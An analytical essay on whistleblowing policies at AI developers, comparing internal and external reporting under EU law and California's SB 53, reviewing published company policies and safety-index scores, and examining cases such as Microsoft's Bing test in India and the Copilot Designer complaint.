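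### The case for reporting internally first

An internal-first rule would require employees to try their company's channel before going to an authority. One argument for it is that colleagues can fix problems faster. If somebody forgot a test, a colleague can run it or withdraw the model the same day, while an official would first have to find out what the test was for. Colleagues also know the context, and may be aware that a similar test covers the new version or that the model is running without internet access. An internal report also keeps details of an unreleased model, or of a hole in a biological filter, among people who already have access to such information.

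The EU's legislators accepted much of this argument but did not require staff to report internally first. National governments must encourage staff to do so where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) explains that internal reports help resolve risks early and prevent unjustified damage to a company's reputation. The Council nevertheless concluded that people had to be able to choose the channel that suited their case, so EU law lets them report directly to an authority and keep their protection.

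Requiring staff to report internally first would do most harm where the internal channel is weakest. An employee who suspects the chief executive would have to alert the company before anyone outside it could secure messages that could be evidence. She would also have to judge whether she had waited long enough, and she might lose her legal protection if she reported outside the company too soon.

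Waiting for a company's response before going to an authority can add more than three months. If an employee reports a breach internally on 2 March, her company has until 9 March to acknowledge it and until 9 June to give feedback. If she then goes to an authority, it has seven days plus three months to do the same, until 16 September. According to the European Parliament summary of the law, the authority can take six months instead of three in justified cases, until 16 December. Had she reported to both on 2 March, the authority's deadline would have been 9 June, or 9 September with the extension. These are maximum periods, and a good company would respond much sooner, but developers can release several models in nine months.

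### Going to an authority at the same time

California's SB 53 also does not require covered employees to report internally first. Under the law, developers may not stop covered employees from taking qualifying concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. OpenAI likewise tells staff in its policy, "We strongly encourage raising concerns through our internal channels", but adds that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority". Anthropic's reporting policy also explains the right to go to authorities.

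Reporting to the company and a regulator at the same time has drawbacks. Once the company knows that a regulator is involved, its lawyers may tell staff to stop discussing the problem, including the people who could fix it. More people also learn the company's secrets. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, but the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal bodies or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets.

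Staff who want to stay anonymous are not always safer reporting to an authority. LawAI points out that SB 53 requires anonymity only for the internal process, and does not require reports to the attorney general to be anonymous or confidential. An authority may also be unable to help. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change their conduct.

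Whether it makes sense to report internally first depends on the breach. If a busy team probably just forgot to run a test, the internal channel is quicker and involving the state would achieve little. If the person accused controls the evidence or the investigation, the employee has good reason to report to the company and the state at the same time. A company that wants to hear first can encourage this by giving employees an independent recipient and a date by which they will get an answer.

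The case for requiring staff to report internally first depends partly on how many whistleblowers already do. If nearly all of them do, the rule would mainly affect the few who had a reason not to. If many go straight outside, companies have a better case that they are losing the chance to fix problems quickly. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about covered employees' reports. This information would be more useful if it included how many of these employees had already told their employer, though it would still omit everyone whose company solved the problem before they needed to go to the state.

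### Going public

Public disclosure usually comes last because published information can't be made secret again. According to OpenAI's EU appendix, the directive may protect someone who goes to the media or a civil society group if they have already reported to the company or an authority and neither took appropriate action in time. It may also protect someone who goes public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

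LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. It therefore does not meet the *Right to Warn* letter's request for protection after official channels fail. If an OpenAI engineer in Dublin and a colleague in San Francisco gave a journalist the same evidence about the same unanswered report, only the engineer in Dublin could cite a law written for that situation.

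### Breaches that fit no outside channel

The right to go to an authority is less useful when a company has broken its own promise but no law. SB 53 has made many such breaches illegal for large developers in California, but not all. A company below the revenue threshold can ignore its framework without violating SB 53. A large developer could also publish one framework to satisfy the law and keep further commitments in a separate voluntary policy, and breaking those would not by itself be a violation. It can also change the framework the law requires, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

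An employee who saw such a breach could still write to the attorney general, who might reply that nothing illegal had happened. SB 53 would protect her only if she was a covered employee who reasonably believed that the breach created a catastrophic danger. In the EU, she would have to connect the broken promise to a breach of EU law. A developer that signs the code commits to implementing its own framework, so skipping a test departs from the code, but whether it also breaches the AI Act is a legal question.

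An independent safety organisation might understand an employee's evidence better than the authorities would, but sending it the evidence doesn't count as a report to an authority under SB 53 or the directive. OpenAI's definition of outside authorities includes regulators, police and legislators, but not private organisations that evaluate models. This distinction mattered in a 2026 dispute over staff contact with METR.

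Companies have a legitimate reason for this limit, since a private organisation could leak the material or use it to campaign against them. But they already share sensitive information with outside evaluators under contract. They could name one or two of those organisations in their reporting policies and state what staff may show them. Without such permission, an employee who asks a trusted expert whether her concern is serious may break the company's confidentiality rules before she has reported anything.

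## Outside pressure to publish and assess the policies

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only leading AI developer with a public reporting policy. That month the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign for the others to publish theirs. Anthropic has since published one policy, and OpenAI has replaced its own with a longer one. AIWI has reviewed both, and the Future of Life Institute scores nine developers on what it can learn about them. None of the nine publishes regular figures on how often staff use its channel or what happens to them afterwards.

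### The Publish Your Policies campaign

More than 35 people and organisations signed AIWI's call, among them former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. AIWI rates companies on three levels of transparency:

- **Level 0:** The company discloses that it has a policy, perhaps with a general promise not to retaliate and a hotline number.
- **Level 1:** It publishes the policy, so outsiders can see who may report, what they may report and who investigates.
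- **Level 2:** It publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and whether staff trust the channel.

In the first ratings, OpenAI reached Level 1, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral reached only Level 0. No company reached Level 2. AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1, but a weak policy can qualify. AIWI's examples of what belongs at that level include feedback deadlines and a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights. OpenAI's three-page policy had neither, but it still qualified because the ratings measure only what a company makes public.

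One argument for publishing the policies is that staff often don't know the rules. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If the policy were public, employees could read it at home without asking anyone or alerting their managers. But AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblower support group, so the interviews can't show how many staff don't know or understand the rules.

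The campaign also argues that internal channels have to work because most people try them first. *Call on AI Companies*, a post promoting the campaign, cites SEC figures showing that three-quarters of the people who received the agency's whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) adds that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. The two figures describe different groups, since the first covers only award recipients. If the groups were the same, people who started inside would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation ((0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3). Some difference would be expected anyway, because a company can't easily punish someone whose report it never hears about. The figures are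 still a reason to improve internal channels, because many people will use those channels whatever the risk.

Some companies supported the campaign. Another, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Companies may send such letters over factual claims or the use of their name rather than a campaign's aims, so the letter alone is weak evidence that the company opposed publication.

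### Two publications, and then a pause

Anthropic published its RSP reporting policy in December 2025, and OpenAI's revision followed in January. AIWI praised Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, because California's SB 53 was about to take effect and Anthropic had signed the EU code, which gives publication as an example of good practice. However, neither SB 53 nor the code required Anthropic to publish the policy.

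It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. Anthropic had already told the Future of Life Institute, in a survey for an edition of the Institute's AI Safety Index, that it expected to share more "in the near future". *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that edition on 2 December. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when AIWI's criticisms arrived. Public attention may have led both companies to act sooner, but neither has said so.

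By 3 June 2026, eleven months after the launch, the Future of Life Institute had still found only two developers with a public whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic's broader policy remained internal. Meta said that all its personnel could read its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy and that its Code of Conduct summarised the policy for everyone else. In 2025, Google had told the Institute that its policy was public and had provided a link to its code of conduct, but the Institute did not count the code as a public whistleblowing policy.

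### AIWI's review of OpenAI's policy

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU's whistleblower directive and with principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. It also checked the policy against OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute. Its outside reviewers included the convenor of the ISO guideline on whistleblowing, a San Francisco employment lawyer and a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation for reporting internally.

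They credited OpenAI with a broad scope, several channels, coverage of contractors and an explicit ban on retaliation. They also found seven problems that they thought would deter well-informed staff from using the system to raise safety concerns. AIWI then made a preliminary assessment of the 2026 text.

| Problem in the 2024 policy | Position in the 2026 policy, according to AIWI |
|---|---|
| Legal controls the process | Partly addressed: Compliance now coordinates it, but its independence from Legal, human resources and executives is unclear |
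| No independent oversight | Open: no governance details and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| No monitoring or public reporting | Open |
| No promise to keep reporters informed | Addressed: acknowledgement, updates and some follow-up |
| Doubtful legal enforceability | Open |
| Confusing scope and recipients | Partly addressed: AI safety concerns are a separate category |
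| No framework for confidentiality | Mostly open: the rule on consent appears only in the EU appendix |

AIWI judged that OpenAI had fully or partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI mostly improved the steps that employees see when they make a report, and changed less about who supervises Compliance or what they can do if they disagree with the outcome.

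AIWI also objected that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't claim attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret, over discussions of a report. An engineer who sued for retaliation might then be unable to see the company lawyers' messages about her. AIWI noted that the policy also leaves out the yearly notice of rights that SB 53 requires companies to give staff. However, OpenAI lets any employee use the anonymous channel for concerns under SB 53, although the law protects only some employees.

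AIWI campaigns for better internal channels, but its guidance to staff suggests that it considers the present ones too risky to use without advice. It recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern at any AI company, and cites the National Whistleblower Center, which tells insiders to generally avoid internal channels.

### Open questions about Anthropic's policy

AIWI has published only first thoughts on Anthropic's policy, based on the December 2025 version. Before a full evaluation, it wanted to clarify how the policy fits with the unpublished ones, exactly which research partners and other outsiders it covers, and why Anthropic describes internal reports about the RSP as legally protected from retaliation. The last question could matter a great deal to a reporter, because she can sue under a statute that protects her, but if the protection rests only on Anthropic's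 promise, she has the same difficulty as an OpenAI employee in showing that a court would enforce it.

AIWI was most impressed by Anthropic's commitment to "measure and verify compliance to this policy" through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. No other frontier developer had publicly promised that. AIWI pointed out that publishing the results would make Anthropic the first AI company to reach Level 2, and that Anthropic had already shared some usage information informally when it reviewed the RSP with METR. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the RSP's promise to release such information periodically.

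### How the AI Safety Index scores whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute publishes its Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition has three whistleblowing indicators: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To judge quality, the Institute scores 29 items from zero to ten. It draws most of them from the ISO guideline, the EU directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and adds some about AI.

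| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage (8) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions (4) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero throughout. The Institute gives no points where it has no information, so a zero can mean that a company either lacks something or hasn't mentioned it. No company scored for tracking effectiveness or for outside certification. Meta's two points for governance come entirely from its training.

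Google hasn't published a policy but scored slightly higher than OpenAI, because the Institute also scores companies' answers to its survey. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions cover whistleblowing, including which breaches staff can report, who receives the reports, what deadlines apply and whether the company's contracts could deter disclosures. Of the five developers, out of nine, that returned the 2026 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered the whistleblowing questions, Z.ai skipped them, and Google said that nothing had changed since 2025. xAI didn't respond, so the Institute relied on the company's 2025 answers.

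OpenAI answered in 2025 that it had no deadlines, and in 2026 that it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave updates within 30. Both times, it left one kind of concern unselected: misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. Anthropic, Google and Meta selected it. OpenAI's policy invites any good-faith safety concern, so Compliance might well accept such a report, but an employee who suspected the company had misled a regulator would have reason to ask first whether the policy covered it.

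The companies differed much less on other questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all chose the best option for investigator independence, which was that investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. In the same 2025 survey, xAI said that its policy explicitly prohibited none of the seven listed forms of retaliation. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that companies answer truthfully.

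A panel of experts grades each company on governance and accountability as a whole, including its legal structure. Each expert decides how much weight to give whistleblowing, so the scores don't translate directly into grades. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. The other four companies received an F.

### Where the reviewers disagree

AIWI supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies, but the two organisations disagree about what OpenAI offers, even on points that should be easy to check in the policy text. AIWI listed anonymous two-way communication among the strengths of the 2024 policy, while the Institute gave the 2026 policy zero for it. The Institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI counted the lack of a separate escalation process for such reports as a gap.

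Both reviewers also credited OpenAI for provisions that might not help an engineer who wants to report a missing test. They praised its new deadlines for acknowledgements and updates, which don't apply to safety concerns. The Institute gave OpenAI ten out of ten for confidentiality, and AIWI's list of remaining gaps doesn't mention that in 2026 OpenAI dropped its ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. A checklist drawn from general standards records whether a deadline or a confidentiality promise exists, but it can easily miss which reports the deadline covers or what the company deleted from its policy.

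The table of scores also appears to contain an error, since Google has ten for each of the four AI-specific items but nine for the group. A ten there would raise its average to about 5.8 and put it first. Differences of a few tenths between the top three companies therefore mean very little. The gap between them and xAI is far too large to be explained by such errors, though part of it may reflect how little xAI disclosed.

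### From the text to the track record

A review of the policy documents can show whether staff may report a breach of the safety framework, who receives the report, and what the company promises to do and by when. Comparing two versions shows what has changed. But an engineer deciding whether to report a skipped test also wants to know whether the company acts on reports and whether the last person to file one still works there, which the documents alone don't show.

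The Future of Life Institute tries to assess this with its third indicator. It defines good practice as an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. It lists no such survey for any of the nine companies, so its experts had to judge mostly from lawsuits, news reports and resignations.

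These sources are biased toward disputes that became public. Meta has used arbitration to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach of her non-disparagement agreement. The experts marked Meta down for this. The case suggests how the company treats some critics, but it is not evidence of what happens to a report sent through its hotline. A British judge dismissed one of the claims against Google, a sales employee's allegation that the company had punished her for whistleblowing. The Institute found no reported cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some of the experts counted that in the companies' favour, while others thought there was little to evaluate.

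### Figures that would show more

Evidence from the channels themselves would be much more direct. The figures in the table overlap heavily with those AIWI wants at Level 2. Each figure can mislead on its own.

| Figure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by type | Whether staff use the channel for framework breaches | Zero reports could mean compliance, ignorance or fear |
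| Share substantiated | How often investigators confirm an allegation | Cases that end without a finding drop out |
| Time to close | Whether answers arrive while the model is still in use | Dismissing reports quickly improves the figure |
| Retaliation complaints and their outcomes | Whether the company enforces its ban | People who fear retaliation may not complain |
| Share of reporters who later leave | Whether people who report keep their careers | Staff leave for other reasons, so it needs a comparison with colleagues |
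| Awareness and trust among staff | How to interpret a low number of reports | Unhappy staff may not answer the survey |

The second row would be a particular problem at OpenAI, where Compliance can close a safety review without deciding whether anyone breached the Preparedness Framework. The company would need to count reports by what the employee alleged, then show how many it investigated, how many it only reviewed, and what changed afterwards.

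Companies in other industries already publish some of this. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases, usually in the annual report.

### The case for withholding them

Trade secrets are a poor reason to keep outcome figures private, because a count of reports contains no model designs. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which has such protections. Even if the trade-secret argument holds for disclosures by individuals, it doesn't apply to totals.

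The risk to reporters is more serious. A large company might receive hundreds of complaints a year about harassment and expenses but only one about its safety framework. In the earlier example of a monitoring lapse, routine log checks left the manager unsure whether anyone had complained. If the company then announced that it had received one framework report that year, the manager could be much surer that someone had complained and go back to guessing which engineer it was.

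Readers can sometimes work out a small number that a company has withheld from the other figures it publishes. If a company says it received 20 reports, of which 12 concerned harassment, seven concerned expenses and "fewer than five" concerned the safety framework, anyone can subtract to find that there was exactly one framework report. To prevent this, the company would have to withhold a second category or round the total. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell a year with no framework reports from a year with four, which is the difference they most want to know about.

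A developer could instead publish three-year totals, after a delay, without breaking them down by team or quarter. Several developers could give their figures to an independent body that published only a combined count, though nobody could then compare the companies. None of these problems justifies withholding the results of a staff survey with hundreds of responses, or the median time to close a report, calculated across all reports.

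Companies also have a legal reason not to publish the number of breaches they substantiate. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaching its own framework, so announcing three substantiated breaches could lead the attorney general to ask about each one. That would benefit the public, but publication could also put pressure on the people investigating reports. They may be more inclined to call a doubtful case inconclusive if they know that every substantiated case will appear in a public total and perhaps in a lawsuit.

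An outside reviewer could reduce that pressure by reading a sample of closed files, including rejected ones, and publishing an opinion on whether the findings were reasonable. The reviewer could see the exact numbers without publishing them. Anthropic could add the hotline's files to its yearly outside review of RSP procedures. OpenAI would have to create such a review, and the reviewer would need access to the cases Compliance handled as safety concerns as well as those it investigated as misconduct.

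## Concerns raised inside OpenAI and Microsoft from 2022 to 2024

The companies don't regularly publish figures on internal concerns, so outsiders mostly learn about them from the few cases that become public. Three early cases involve OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Some OpenAI staff believed that Microsoft had skipped a safety review, an OpenAI researcher warned the directors about weak security, and a Microsoft engineer wanted his company to withdraw an image generator.

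### Microsoft's test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or later deployment. This rule worked much like part of a safety framework, though OpenAI did not yet have its Preparedness Framework.

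In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI governance researcher at the time, later told the New York Times for a June 2024 article that he had heard Microsoft started the test without the joint safety board's approval.

The published accounts don't mention a formal report. According to Kokotajlo, the joint safety board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. OpenAI's directors, who sat on a separate board, heard about it informally when an employee told one of the independent directors after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended that meeting without mentioning the test. The Wall Street Journal reported this detail, as cited in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's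 ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. The employee could not have used OpenAI's Integrity Line, which did not exist yet.

Kokotajlo said the joint safety board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely. After the wider release in February 2023, the chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that a user had complained about the chatbot in November 2022, during the test in India.

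The unreviewed test was one of the red flags that led the directors to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an article on the evidence in a 2026 trial. They removed him about a year after the test and eight months after GPT-4's release. They could no longer prevent the test, but they could still judge whether he was keeping them informed. Altman returned within days, after 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding his reinstatement and the board's resignation.

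Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied in June 2024 that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with the approval of a predecessor to the joint safety board. Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This is consistent with Shaw's denial, but it doesn't establish which model Microsoft was running there two years later.

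Kokotajlo's evidence about the missing approval was second-hand, but Microsoft probably did test an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal and the article on the trial both identify the model as GPT-4, and the Journal reported that a director learned of the test from a different employee. Shaw's reference to a predecessor doesn't settle whether the test needed approval, because Microsoft itself dates the joint safety board's processes to 2021. Whether the company broke the rule depends on which model it used and whether anyone had approved the test. An investigator with the deployment logs and the joint board's records could have settled both points quickly.

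Getting those logs might have been harder. Today OpenAI would accept a report about such a test as an AI safety concern, but Microsoft would hold much of the evidence, and OpenAI's Compliance team has no authority over Microsoft's staff. A joint review body needs a joint way to investigate breaches, because otherwise each company can examine only its own evidence.

### What the directors could check for themselves

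The directors had other reasons to doubt what they heard about safety approvals. Altman claimed that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one. The blogger thezvi lists this in *OpenAI #12* among the main findings of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Toner has also said the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

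Mira Murati testified in May 2026 that, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Earlier reporting had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and said that OpenAI's lead counsel denied giving that advice. Even thezvi, a severe critic of Altman, thought the decision to skip the review was "not crazy", but he objected that Altman had misrepresented the lawyer's opinion.

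Murati gave this evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Musk owned a competing AI developer and was seeking $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, and that Murati ran her own AI start-up. Both therefore had interests that conflicted with OpenAI's. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, which makes it less likely that she invented the story out of an old grudge.

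Murati had been one of the directors' main sources before they removed Altman. According to thezvi's summary, Altman responded to her complaints about his management by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. When the directors dismissed him, they said little about their reasons, largely to protect her. They did not explain the decision even to Murati, whom they had asked to become interim chief executive. She pressed them for a fuller justification, and then she and most of the staff turned against them.

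The directors kept their source's name secret, so they could not give the staff an explanation that might have persuaded them. Confidential reports often create this problem when the evidence would identify the source. The directors might have avoided some of it by first confirming the source's claims through records that other people also held, such as the joint safety board's list of approvals. They could then have cited those records without naming her.

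### An inquiry without a confidential route

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2024) reported that its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents, and that OpenAI said many employees cooperated. The firm found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, but concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board in March 2024.

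Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement, since many employees may have been willing to speak under their own names. But Altman was running the company again while the lawyers investigated. An employee with damaging evidence about him had more to fear from an interview than one who supported him, so the lawyers could have interviewed many people and still missed some of the most important evidence. OpenAI opened its anonymous line the month after the inquiry ended.

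### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on managing the risks of powerful AI models. He was not reporting a breach when he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company inadequately protected its algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He was particularly worried about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

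After a major security incident, Aschenbrenner sent a memo to OpenAI's directors. He later said that human resources told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese espionage, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board (summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*). He said the company also asked him, in interviews before his dismissal, about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to OpenAI and what he had done during Altman's removal.

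OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, writing for The Information, attributed this to a person with knowledge of the situation and said it was unclear what he had leaked. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that in 2023 he had written a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures that future AI would require, and had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. "That's the leak," he said, as quoted by NDTV. OpenAI found the document by going through his computer, according to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*.

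The company alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denies. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he also said OpenAI told him it was firing him for raising security concerns with the board. Both reasons could have contributed. A manager might only warn most employees for sharing such a document, but dismiss one who had already been warned for writing to the board. In that case, the leak would have prompted the dismissal, but the employee would have kept his job if he had never written to the board.

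A third possible motive is hostility to the safety researchers around Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever and appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time and reportedly for the same reason. Nobody has reported that Izmailov sent the board a memo, which slightly strengthens the company's explanation. But he too had worked on safety, so his dismissal doesn't rule out hostility to that group. An investigator would want to know whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone outside the group for sharing similar documents.

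The warning may be the most important part of Aschenbrenner's story for other employees. He says OpenAI gave it to him specifically for contacting the board, before the leak allegation that makes his dismissal hard to interpret. It should also be easier to verify, because companies normally record official warnings in personnel files. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for giving the directors information about a risk they were responsible for overseeing. Directors who want such information need to tell both staff and human resources that employees may write to the board.

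Aschenbrenner did unusually well after leaving. Two months later, he published a long essay about the future of AI, and he then built a hedge fund on its ideas (Fortune, 2025). An engineer without his public profile is unlikely to do as well.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, worked on AI products for the company's retail customers. In December 2023, he warned Microsoft that its image generator, Copilot Designer, was producing violent and sexual pictures, Windows Central reported. Copilot Designer was based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Jones was especially worried that it could add harmful content to an image when the request was harmless. In a letter that The Durango Herald quotes, he wrote that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced an image of a sexually objectified woman.

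Jones first reported the problem inside Microsoft. By his account, the company referred him to OpenAI, and Microsoft's legal team asked him to remove a public letter he had written about DALL-E 3. Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* also records his allegation that the lawyers blocked his attempts to alert the public. Microsoft may have had a legitimate reason to want the letter offline, because publicising the security vulnerabilities Jones believed he had found could have helped people exploit them before OpenAI fixed them. But removing the letter would not make the product safer unless someone also took responsibility for fixing it.

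The referral made that less certain. OpenAI made the underlying model and Microsoft ran the product, so each company could reasonably regard a fault as the other's problem. Jones also had little standing at OpenAI, and even OpenAI's current policy might not cover an engineer at a partner company. Microsoft could have kept the case open itself and asked OpenAI for a technical answer, which would have given Jones a single contact.

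He met US Senate staff in February 2024, and on 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. He said he had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating to mature. ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* reports that he also asked the directors to commission an independent investigation. He wrote to the directors and the regulator on the same day, which gave the directors no time to respond first, but he had already spent three months trying to get the problem fixed.

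Jones was still a Microsoft employee when he sent the letters. Microsoft had refused to withdraw the product, and it responded to the letters by citing its "robust internal reporting channels". The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to say more, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024).

The images were hardly in dispute, since CNBC journalists produced similar ones with the same tool. Jones and Microsoft disagreed about whether the fault justified withdrawing the product, and about whether the company's channels had dealt with it properly. Reasonable people could differ on withdrawal. The age rating was a much simpler question, because a reviewer could have compared it with the images in an afternoon. When an employee asks for several things at once, a company should answer each separately, so that it doesn't neglect the smaller requests when it refuses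 the largest.

### Why public cases are a poor sample

All three concerns became public at least partly because someone was unhappy with the response. If an OpenAI employee had told a manager about the Indian test and Microsoft had paused it that afternoon for a review, outsiders would probably never have heard of it. Badly handled concerns are therefore overrepresented among the public cases.

Suppose that staff at a company raise 100 serious concerns, and that 1 per cent of the concerns it handles well become public, compared with 40 per cent of those it handles badly. If the company handles ten badly, outsiders can expect to hear about four of them and 0.9 of the other 90, so about 82 per cent of the public cases will be failures. If it handles 50 badly, outsiders can expect to hear about 20 failures and 0.5 successes, so about 98 per cent of the public cases will be failures.

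If someone reads about three public cases drawn at random, the chance that all three are failures is about 54 per cent at the first company (0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82, before rounding) and 93 per cent at the second. That result is less than twice as likely at the second company, even though it mishandles five times as many concerns. The total number of public cases would be more informative, since outsiders could expect about five at the first company and 20 at the second, but they would also need to know how many concerns staff had raised in all.

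Many failures also stay private. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which banned criticising the company, and was prepared to lose equity he valued at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. Few people would take that risk. Even those who speak publicly may leave out the most useful details because confidentiality agreements still bind them. Platformer observed that the Indian test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times article, and warned readers not to expect dramatic allegations.

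Kokotajlo had also raised a broader concern in 2023, when he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against the risks of AI. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. When a manager agrees with a concern but does nothing, the employee has no refusal to appeal and quite possibly no written record.

Other concerns have become public only through anonymous sources. Three people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests before the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Before testing began, the company had invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. The sources withheld their names because they feared retaliation, according to the article, which the Sun Journal republished. Pressure to finish quickly is not a breach if the team completes every test the framework requires. Readers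 can't tell whether anyone used the Integrity Line, which had opened only weeks earlier, or whether OpenAI investigated.

A single well-documented case can reveal a weakness that a company should fix, even if such cases are rare. For example, a director apparently learned about the Indian test's missing safety approval only when an employee happened to mention it after a meeting. OpenAI could have prevented a repeat by sending the joint safety board's approvals directly to the directors, without first working out how often Altman had failed to pass on such information.

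Lawsuits reveal some cases that nobody would have volunteered. Murati described the disputed approval because Musk had sued OpenAI over its corporate structure, and she might never have spoken about it publicly otherwise. But lawyers ask questions that help their side, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to ask her about models that went through the joint safety board without trouble.

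## Concerns raised inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and three dismissals

In 2026, staff at AI developers increasingly raised concerns in groups, and often in public. They signed a petition, organised in group chats and asked executives to pause. The published accounts mention no report through a hotline. OpenAI then dismissed three members of its safety staff who had raised concerns internally and talked to outside experts. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information, which they denied.

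### A petition, group chats and anonymous sources

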